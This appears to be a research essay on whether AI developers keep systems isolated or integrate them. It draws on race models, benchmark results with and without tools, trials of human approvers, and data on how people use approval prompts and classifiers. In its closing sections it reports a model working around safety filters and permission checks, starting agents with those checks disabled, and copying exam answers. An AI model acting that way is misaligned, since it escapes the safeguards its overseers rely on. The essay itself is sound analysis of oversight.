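Making integration safer can leave both developers worse off. If *x* is 32 in the invented game, both isolate and each gets 50. If a new monitoring tool reduces *x* to 25, both integrate and each gets 50 − 50 = 0.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. Each state's knowledge of a technology can rise through three levels. In each period, a state can either wait or use a more or less powerful version of the technology. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both states. The danger disappears at the highest level of knowledge, so states have a reason to wait.

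In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states use it at once. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20 per cent, the leader can wait too, and if the other state catches up, both use a weaker and safer version. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to use the most powerful version at once, making a disaster more likely overall. These figures describe the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, so states that failed to coordinate could do worse.

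Stafford and colleagues apply the result to autonomous weapons. Major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons because they feared terrible mistakes without a human in the loop. Partial safety improvements might persuade governments to remove the human while large risks remained. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that AI laboratories may have responded similarly to training models on people's ratings of their answers. This training makes models more reliable, which may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous ones. A better sandbox or an automatic monitor could likewise make an owner confident enough to abandon isolation.

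This effect probably cancels part of the benefit of safety research more often than all of it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of a related model by Trager, Dafoe and others. Safety research can raise the total risk in that model, but only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety improvements help most where developers already run their systems at the highest performance they can reach, because those developers cannot respond by taking more risk. By the same reasoning, better monitoring would clearly help with a developer that has already integrated everything, but its effect on one that still isolates is harder to predict.

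### The size of the prize

In all these models, rivals take risks because winning is valuable. Many people who write about AI races expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, or enough power to dominate everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They expect the leader to use its better AI to build weapons that could disable an opponent's defences cheaply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive.

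People who hold the dominance doctrine assume that the winner can control its AI. Those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect equally rapid progress but think humans will probably lose control, in which case the winner suffers the disaster too. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without letting one actor prevail over all the others. In the invented game, the first group believes *D* is large, the second that *x* is large, and the third that both are moderate, so people can agree about how competition works and still disagree about whether rivals will integrate.

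*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players who each choose between racing and a moratorium, for a prize whose size can vary. A player who wins safely gets 1, and one who loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so when *W* is small, a safe win is worth little more than a safe loss. The benefit of racing also depends on how predictable the technology is. When two equal players face little uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), racing against a rival that has paused raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. With ten times as much uncertainty, the chance rises only to 54 per cent.

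Whether developers isolate depends on how large the prize for integrating alone is compared with the expected loss from an accident. If a lone integrator in the invented game could take only 5 points from its rival, both developers would isolate a system with an expected accident loss of *x* = 20. But an ordinary customer-service system might have an expected loss of only 2, and then both would integrate it.

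### Repeated choices and hidden ones

In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses once, but real developers can see what a rival does and respond. Suppose the two invented developers choose every year, with *x* at 20. Each isolates as long as the other does, and integrates permanently if the other ever integrates. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 10 points that year and loses 40 in every later year.

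Let δ be the value today of one point received next year. Isolation holds if

δ ≥ (30 − *x*) / (30 + *x*).

At *x* = 20 the limit is 0.2, so even very impatient developers would isolate, but at *x* = 5 it rises to about 0.71. Cooperation is harder when the danger is small, because mutual integration is then a mild punishment. Secrecy makes it harder still. If δ is 0.9, the arrangement survives at *x* = 20 even if a developer can integrate unnoticed for 15 years, but at *x* = 5 it survives only if the rival notices within three. Two developers who have both integrated may stay that way, since neither gains by isolating first.

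Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. A threshold of safe capability rises at a fixed rate *g*, set between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm goes above the threshold, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard:

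- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no equilibrium in their basic analysis keeps both at the safe pace permanently.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria.
- If it is higher still, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one example, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows temporarily for a rival that never slows gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the leader race. Two firms in the same position could do better by both keeping to the safe pace, provided each expected the other to do so.

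Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier in this model because the safe threshold rises faster, so a cautious firm can develop faster and gives up less by not racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such progress can make restraint harder because it makes the reckless option safer. Research that makes an isolated adviser more useful should therefore help to preserve isolation, while research that makes integrated agents safer could weaken it.

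Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with these remarks and ask why such a slowdown is so difficult. In their model, a firm that stops development can't restart it. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, it continues if another month would add 3 per cent to profits and a 2 per cent risk of disaster.

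If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than when the risk equals the gain. Either firm can stop then, knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms detect a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster is certain in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

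Developers can easily see when a rival sells an AI agent to the public, but they have much more trouble finding out how much authority a rival gives AI systems internally. The models with delayed detection probably fit internal integration better, which suggests that isolation would be harder to maintain within companies.

### Leads and private losses

A developer with a long lead should be able to isolate its AI and still stay ahead. In the public-information version of *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses its whole advantage to increase safety. But only the winner's precautions matter in that model, so a reckless team that loses does no damage.

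In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind can cause a disaster. According to the published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it waits until it has caught up if it is far behind or doesn't much mind losing. If it badly wants to win and its technology is good enough to give it a chance, it takes risks. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In that situation, the race becomes safer once the gap closes. A lead therefore protects isolation only if the followers cannot win by taking risks or don't care enough to try. Stafford and Trager (2022) add in *The IAEA Solution* that the leader can also share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

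Making a developer bear all the harm from its own accidents also reduces the incentive to integrate. In the invented game, an integrator bears only half of the 2*x* in harm that its system does to the two developers. If it bore the full amount, a lone integrator would get 80 − 2*x*, and integration would stop being worthwhile at *x* = 15 instead of 30. At *x* = 20, both developers would isolate without needing to trust each other. Below 15, they would still integrate. Stafford and colleagues' main results also held when each state bore the harm from its own disasters, because the prize for winning was enough to make states take risks.

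The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) works in this way too. A company that develops unsafely advances 1.5 steps per round, while a safe company advances one. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development is the better choice in any single round, but a company that takes risks may have an accident at the end and lose all its earnings and any prize, though its rival loses nothing. A company therefore has a selfish reason to be careful only if it gives enough weight to a loss that comes late.

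### What the models can establish

The main models differ in how much freedom they give the rivals and how much the rivals can see:

| Model | What each rival chooses | Can it choose again? | What it sees of its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A level of precautions | No | Nothing, or their capabilities |
| Stafford and colleagues | Whether to use a technology, and how powerful a version | Yes, until the race ends | Their level of knowledge |
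| Fudenberg and Koh, safe-pace model | A speed of development | Yes, at any time | Their capabilities, at once or after a delay |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping model | When to stop | No, stopping is final | Whether they have stopped, at once or after a delay |

All four models reward whoever is ahead, and their basic versions assume that a disaster harms every rival. They also treat each firm or state as a single rational actor, so they leave out most of the other motives for release that Sotala describes, such as moral conviction. Some leave out choices that could matter a good deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to build general AI, has two identical players who learn about safety at a fixed rate. The paper suggests letting players choose how much to invest in safety research as a natural extension.

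Under the model's assumptions, the invented game shows that sensible developers may all integrate even when all of them would prefer isolation. The repeated version shows that competition does not always defeat isolation. Mathematics alone cannot determine the actual values of *x* and *D*.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how competition affects the time and risk involved in moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. If only one laboratory adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down, but by less than they would under a common limit.

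However, the 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories chose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore cannot confirm that real laboratories race this fast, but it can show how strong the competition would have to be. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Without a contest for commercial leadership, a laboratory would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.75 points, even though it ignores the harm to its rivals, so the contest has to account for the difference.

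The result is also sensitive to the inputs. Removing the contest closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, but only 69 per cent of it if that chance is 25 per cent. Both figures fall if Gan first makes the laboratories take account of the harm to their rivals. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no amount of competition makes the laboratories choose the assumed speed.

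The variables in these models are precautions, speed and research spending, not isolation itself, so the models apply to isolation only if isolating a system slows its owner down. If an isolated adviser were almost as useful as an integrated agent, *D* would be close to zero, and both hypothetical developers would isolate even if the risk were small.

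## Experiments on access, autonomy and human approval

The models do not establish how much an owner loses by isolating its system. Tests of one AI model with and without tools can measure part of that loss, and trials with human advisers and approvers can help show whether the employee's involvement in the bottleneck example is worth the thirty minutes it takes.

### The same model with and without tools

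Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions, in dozens of subjects, that even specialists find difficult. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways the company gives the test to its Claude models. In one, the model has only its own reasoning. In the other, it can also search the web, open pages, and write and run code. The cap on how much text the model can process is the same in both, so the tools are probably the main reason for any difference in score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, gives further scores. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published results, adds a pair of scores from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

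| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools helped every model, but the strongest one least. They removed about 30 per cent of the DeepSeek model's errors but only about 10 per cent of Fable 5.1's. A stronger model presumably knows or can work out more of what a weaker one has to look up. Differences of a point or so mean little, since Anthropic's September document gives the gain for Opus 5 as 7.0 points instead of 8.4.

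Isolation seems to lower scores on this exam less than it used to. Fable 5.1 without tools even beat the older Opus 4.8 with them. But in a competition, the relevant comparison is with a rival that integrates its model. The DeepSeek model trailed Fable 5.1 by 18 points when neither had tools. With tools, it came within a point of Fable 5.1 without them. A leader that isolated its model would therefore have lost almost its whole lead over a follower that didn't. The comparison is rough because each company reported its own scores and DeepSeek did not specify which tools it allowed.

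The exam probably understates what access is worth to a business. Its questions are meant to be ones that a quick web search won't answer, and they don't depend on private records. If an employee asks which customers are late with their payments, even a more capable model can't answer without access to today's accounts.

Web access can also inflate a score, because people discuss the exam online. Anthropic blocks sites known to host these discussions. It also has a second model read the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the tested model copied it from such a site. The remaining error seems small. Anthropic (2026) lowered the score of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent after better detection found three more cases of cheating.

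In mathematics the gain from tools nearly disappears. Anthropic's models tried each of the 49 problems in ArXivMath, a set taken from recent research papers, four times. Tools raised Opus 5's score from 90.8 to 91.3 per cent, or one more correct answer in 196 attempts. They raised the score of Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, from 91.3 to 93.9 per cent, or five more correct answers. Opus 5 also scored all 42 points on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, and 29 points were enough for a gold medal.

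Other tasks require access. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find facts that are hard to locate on the open web, and Opus 5 answered 90.8 per cent of the questions correctly. A disconnected copy would have to answer from memory or guess.

Programming falls in between, because a system needs to act to do it well, but not necessarily on the outside world. In a test called ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way, without internet access. Opus 5's code passed 83 per cent of the hidden tests after one working session and 93 per cent after five. So an agent confined to a sandbox can still gain a great deal from trial and error, as the choices on Gwern's list suggested.

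Anthropic's figures suggest that a different kind of restriction also lowers performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter filters that block requests on subjects such as cyberattacks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. The standard errors are up to two points each, so chance may account for part of the gap. Still, the filters seem to have lowered the score on this test by about as much as losing all tools lowered Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic sold the filtered version to the general public despite its lower score.

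### When the gain comes from better memory

Comparing a bare model with a commercial product can mislead, because the product usually has better software around it as well as more access. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, is an unusually clear example. The model sees the board as text, chooses a move, sees the result, and has to work out the rules and the goal. A program called a harness passes the board to the model and carries out its moves.

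*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports results from two harnesses for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent at best with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. On the games Astra solved with both, the second harness was about 3.7 times faster and used half as much text.

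Neither harness gave Astra access to a search engine or a database, so the better score did not come from either. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The other also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record of a long game when it would otherwise run out of room. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, since even with no extra reasoning Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness, far above its best score with the first.

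OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once a game's history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it produced to a sixth of the earlier amount.

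Careless comparisons still spread quickly. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though the scores came from different harnesses.

An owner can improve an AI system's memory without connecting it to a network. If a firm's isolated adviser performs badly because it forgets every conversation, the firm may blame isolation and connect it to the network, when changing its settings would have recovered most of the lost performance. Experiments that vary access and memory together will likewise overstate how much isolation reduces performance. Anthropic's test on Humanity's Last Exam largely avoids this problem because the model had no help condensing long sessions in either condition.

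### Whether an approver improves the result

Better software also makes the AI's part of the work faster. Anthropic found that ten copies of Opus 5 working as a team finished BrowseComp questions 5.9 times faster than one copy, with slightly better results. A person who has to read the answer still takes as long as before, so it matters a lot what their reading contributes.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To combine experiments with different scales, it used Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. By this measure, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to improve on both when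 people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone.

An owner could take the 0.64 as a reason to buy an AI adviser, and the 0.23 as a reason to later remove the person it advises. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required people to make a decision, as approval does. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used a modern language model.

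Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 American doctors. The doctors worked through written descriptions of difficult cases, and graders scored their reasoning. Half the doctors could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

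The doctors gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, although the model performed very well alone. Part of the gap may come from how they used it, so the result may be weaker evidence for the competition argument than it seems. When GPT-4 worked alone, it received a prompt the researchers had carefully developed, while the doctors asked whatever they liked. A hospital could train its doctors to ask better questions, or build the good prompt into the software, without letting the model treat patients.

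Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested newer models on a business decision. They chose 30 American technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the outcome. Each model read anonymous summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more, until it had compared every pair in both orders. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

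Csaszar and colleagues then compared each ranking with the money actually raised, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. The best investor reached 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Merging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person who makes the final decision adds more errors than they remove.

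A simple calculation shows how overruling the model can lower accuracy. The best model put about 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order. The paper gives the best investor's accuracy as 67 per cent in one place and about 60 in others. If we use the higher figure and assume that the two make their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 40 pairs in every 100, with the model right in 26 of those and the investor in 14. An investor who overruled the model in every disagreement would therefore lower accuracy from 79 to 67 per cent. Overruling it in a random half of the disagreements would lower accuracy to 73 per cent.

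To improve on the model, the investor would have to be right in more than half of the cases where they overruled it. Even an investor who is usually less accurate than the model could do this if they could tell when they had information it lacked. Csaszar and colleagues merged the two rankings by formula, which gave people no chance to use that judgement. They acknowledge that people and models might do better by working together during the forecasting.

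The result is also less decisive than it looks from the headline figures. With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified the best model after the outcomes were known, whereas an owner who wanted to remove the human would have to choose a model before knowing which would perform best. The average across 19 models was about 0.51, only slightly above the best investor's score, and some models that do well on other tests did badly here. In a second sample of projects, which only the models ranked, the order of the models by performance was only moderately similar.

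The managers even did well by the measure that an investor would probably care about most. Their top five projects captured 85 per cent of the money that the five most successful projects raised, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's top five. Several models did about as well as the managers or slightly better. One project raised more than a third of all the money in the sample, so a ranking that was poor overall could still be profitable if it put that project near the top.

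Approval can be worth keeping for the same reason, because some of an approver's mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that letting a disaster through harms a firm 100 times as much as a needless refusal. The approver then breaks even if only about one refusal in a hundred prevents a disaster. The trials mostly counted right and wrong answers, so this approver would have scored badly in them.

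The design of the software also affects how people behave as approvers. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Camuffo and others, which found that an AI assistant's design affected whether users thought critically about its advice or delegated the decision to it. A firm might therefore get more from its approvers by redesigning the assistant before concluding that they add nothing.

### How the human's part in chess shrank

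Chess has a longer record than any of these trials. In "advanced chess", a person and a computer play as partners against another such pair. At first, according to Gwern, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, people who were not grandmasters let programs do most of the playing, but still won games by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, Gwern writes, victories came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

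IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If Gwern's date is right, people remained useful partners to chess programs for about ten years after that. When a system first outperforms people on average, their judgement can still be useful, since they may recognise the positions it handles badly. But their contribution did end, and nobody had to decide that it should, because players who interfered less with their programs won more.

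Ten years in chess is a poor guide to how long human approval will remain useful in other fields. Chess programs improved steadily at a game whose rules never changed, and players soon learned from the result whether intervening had helped. A manager who overrules an AI's hiring recommendation may never find out whether overruling it was a mistake, so organizations could keep requiring approval long after it stopped helping, or drop it while it was still valuable.

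Gwern adds that human error now causes the great majority of airline accidents, and that pilots who oversee an autopilot may not make flying safer overall. Accident figures can't show whether these pilots make flying safer, because they omit every flight on which a pilot corrected a fault and landed normally.

### Advice in unskilled hands

In the trials so far, people could act on the advice simply by writing down an answer. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested advice that had to be carried out by hand. In their laboratory study in biology, some of the 153 novices could consult AI models, while the others used only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

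With 153 people, that is about four successes in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. It does suggest that good instructions were not enough for a beginner to complete the whole procedure. Someone also has to notice when a sample looks wrong and know what to do about it.

This result can support either side of the argument about isolation. It is encouraging for anyone trying to stop an AI from helping people do dangerous things, because so much depends on the user's own skill. But it also suggests that a firm whose AI can only advise untrained staff would be at a disadvantage against a rival whose AI controls laboratory robots. The disadvantage would be much smaller for a firm with experienced technicians to carry out the AI's instructions.

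The trial used models from mid-2025, and their successors are more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Although this judgement came from the company's own assessment rather than a randomised trial, it makes the failure rate in Hong's study a weak guide to what novices could do with newer models.

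### Answers that a machine can check

An AI that only advises is at the smallest disadvantage when its answer is complete in itself and easy to check. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author or repeat the reasoning.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented proofs that solved or made substantial progress on ten old problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the published files contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder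 for an unproved step.

In the account Zvi quotes, finding all the solutions cost roughly $2,000, while Willison (2026) says each cost less than $2,000. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Failures matter less to an owner with a reliable checker, because the owner pays for the computing but nobody has to review the bad proofs, however many there are.

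The checker also removes most of the delay from human review without giving the AI any authority to act. It runs on the same disconnected machine and does the slowest part of the review, so a person only has to read a short statement of what the AI has proved. That reading still requires care, because Lean can confirm that a proof matches its formal statement but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Since tools would also add little, a developer that sold only mathematical proofs could probably isolate its system and stay competitive.

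Much of this advantage disappears without a formal version. OpenAI submitted proofs to First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that the company released in October 2026, those with a complete Lean proof need little checking, but each of the others has to wait for a specialist to read it.

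Software is harder to check than a formal proof, even though programmers can test it automatically. Anthropic examined Fable 5.1's failures on a programming test called DeepSWE and found that the hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions because they differed from the one the test's author had in mind. The company has an interest in explaining away its model's failures, but this is a well-known problem with software tests. On another test, FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored lower when it worked harder, because it made more small changes that nobody had asked for. A human reviewer could correct some of these quickly, since removing a stray comment takes seconds.

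### What nobody has measured

Most of these experiments used short tasks, and few involved the long chains of dependent steps for which the bottleneck argument is strongest. A question on Humanity's Last Exam has one answer, and the managers in the Kickstarter study made three comparisons each. FrontierSWE is a longer test, with 34 engineering and research projects on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1. But the agents worked alone, and there was no comparison group that had to stop and ask for approval, so the scores can't show how much that requirement would have reduced performance.

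The participants also had no rivals. A doctor in Goh's trial didn't lose patients to a clinic with a faster system, and exam scores don't measure how many customers a company would lose if its AI scored four points lower. Competition could also change what the advice is worth. Csaszar and colleagues expect that if every firm can buy the same good forecasts, the advantage will pass to firms with their own data and the ability to act on a forecast sooner. An isolated firm gives up both, so its disadvantage could grow even if its AI adviser were as accurate as its rivals'.

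In a direct test, a company with many similar branches would randomly assign half of them to use a model as an isolated adviser and the other half to run the same model as an agent with access to their records and payments. After some months, the company could compare the work done, the mistakes made and the customers lost. None of the experiments described here comes close to this. Even the human-AI trials tested individuals or compared separate forecasts, while much of the claimed benefit of integration comes from coordinating the work of many people.

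Such a trial would also need to be large to detect the accidents that isolation is supposed to prevent. When Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that the model worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, or started other agents with their permission checks turned off, in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. At that rate, a branch whose agent handled 100 tasks a day would see at most one incident every 100 days on average, and most incidents would do no serious damage. A company could run the trial for a year, find that the integrated branches did better on every measure, and still know very little about the risk of a disaster.

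## How companies use AI: advice, approval and autonomy in practice

AI companies and their customers have been deciding how much access and authority to give their systems since 2022. They have left a record of their choices, the reasons they gave and, in a few cases, what they gained, but nobody has published a trial like the one with matched branches.

### From chatbots to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was close to a disconnected adviser. People reached it over the internet, but the model could not look anything up and answered from what it had learned in training. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT read web pages, run code and use other companies' services. The company explained that users wanted information too recent or too personal to be in the training data.

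| Date | Product | What the system could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answer questions from its training alone |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Read live web pages, run code, use outside services |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Read a screen, move the cursor and type |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Carry out tasks in a web browser, with the user taking over for passwords and payment details |
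| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | Edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, with approval |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex | Work on code alone in a cloud sandbox |
| October 2025 | Sandbox for Claude Code | Run many commands without approval, inside fixed limits |
| March 2026 | Auto mode for Claude Code | Act once an automatic check, not the user, has approved |

The companies mostly justified these changes by pointing to what users could not otherwise do. When Anthropic taught its Claude models general computer skills, it explained that they could then use ordinary software, so nobody would have to build a special tool for each task. It introduced auto mode because the usual approvals meant that a user could not start a large task and walk away, as it explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

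When OpenAI launched Codex, the agent had no internet access while it worked. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI let users turn access on so that the agent could install software packages and run tests that needed outside resources. Access stayed off by default.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar change inside the company. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic reports that its developers are more productive as a result. It reasons that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, what it gives up by not deploying them (the isolation cost) grows until it outweighs the risk, as long as the company can limit the damage.

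Rivals do not appear in any of these explanations. OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic's computer-use model, and Codex three months after Claude Code. This timing could reflect a race, but it would look much the same if both companies had simply trained good enough models at about the same time.

Agents have not displaced advisory chatbots. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations were scaling up chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20 per cent for agents. But many chatbots can now search the web or a company's documents, so their popularity is not evidence that firms choose strict isolation.

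### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code is unusually well documented because Anthropic publishes figures on how people use it. By default, the agent has needed a person's approval before it changes a file or runs most commands, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent.

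Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Users seem to have interrupted mostly to steer the work. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied a correction or missing technical context, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

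The figures may overstate the effect of experience. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the bottleneck argument is strongest for complex work, and it makes sense that people drop approvals there first. Claude classified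 the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower.

Anthropic judges that people still give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns changed much: the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so users' growing trust may have contributed as well as the models' ability. If competition were forcing every user to integrate AI as far as the technology allowed, the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy users give them would be hard to explain.

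Many people who keep permission prompts turned on seem to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is weak evidence by itself. But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. They evidently think harder about one large decision than about dozens of small ones. An organisation that wants people to consider what they approve might therefore do better to ask them less often. However, a person who has approved a sensible plan will not catch a dangerous step that the agent adds later.

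Anthropic also had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

People refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. A firm that used both checks and stopped whatever either one caught would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 using the classifier alone. The gain of about half a percentage point would have required interrupting someone at every prompt.

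The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the users' own settings support the same conclusion. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

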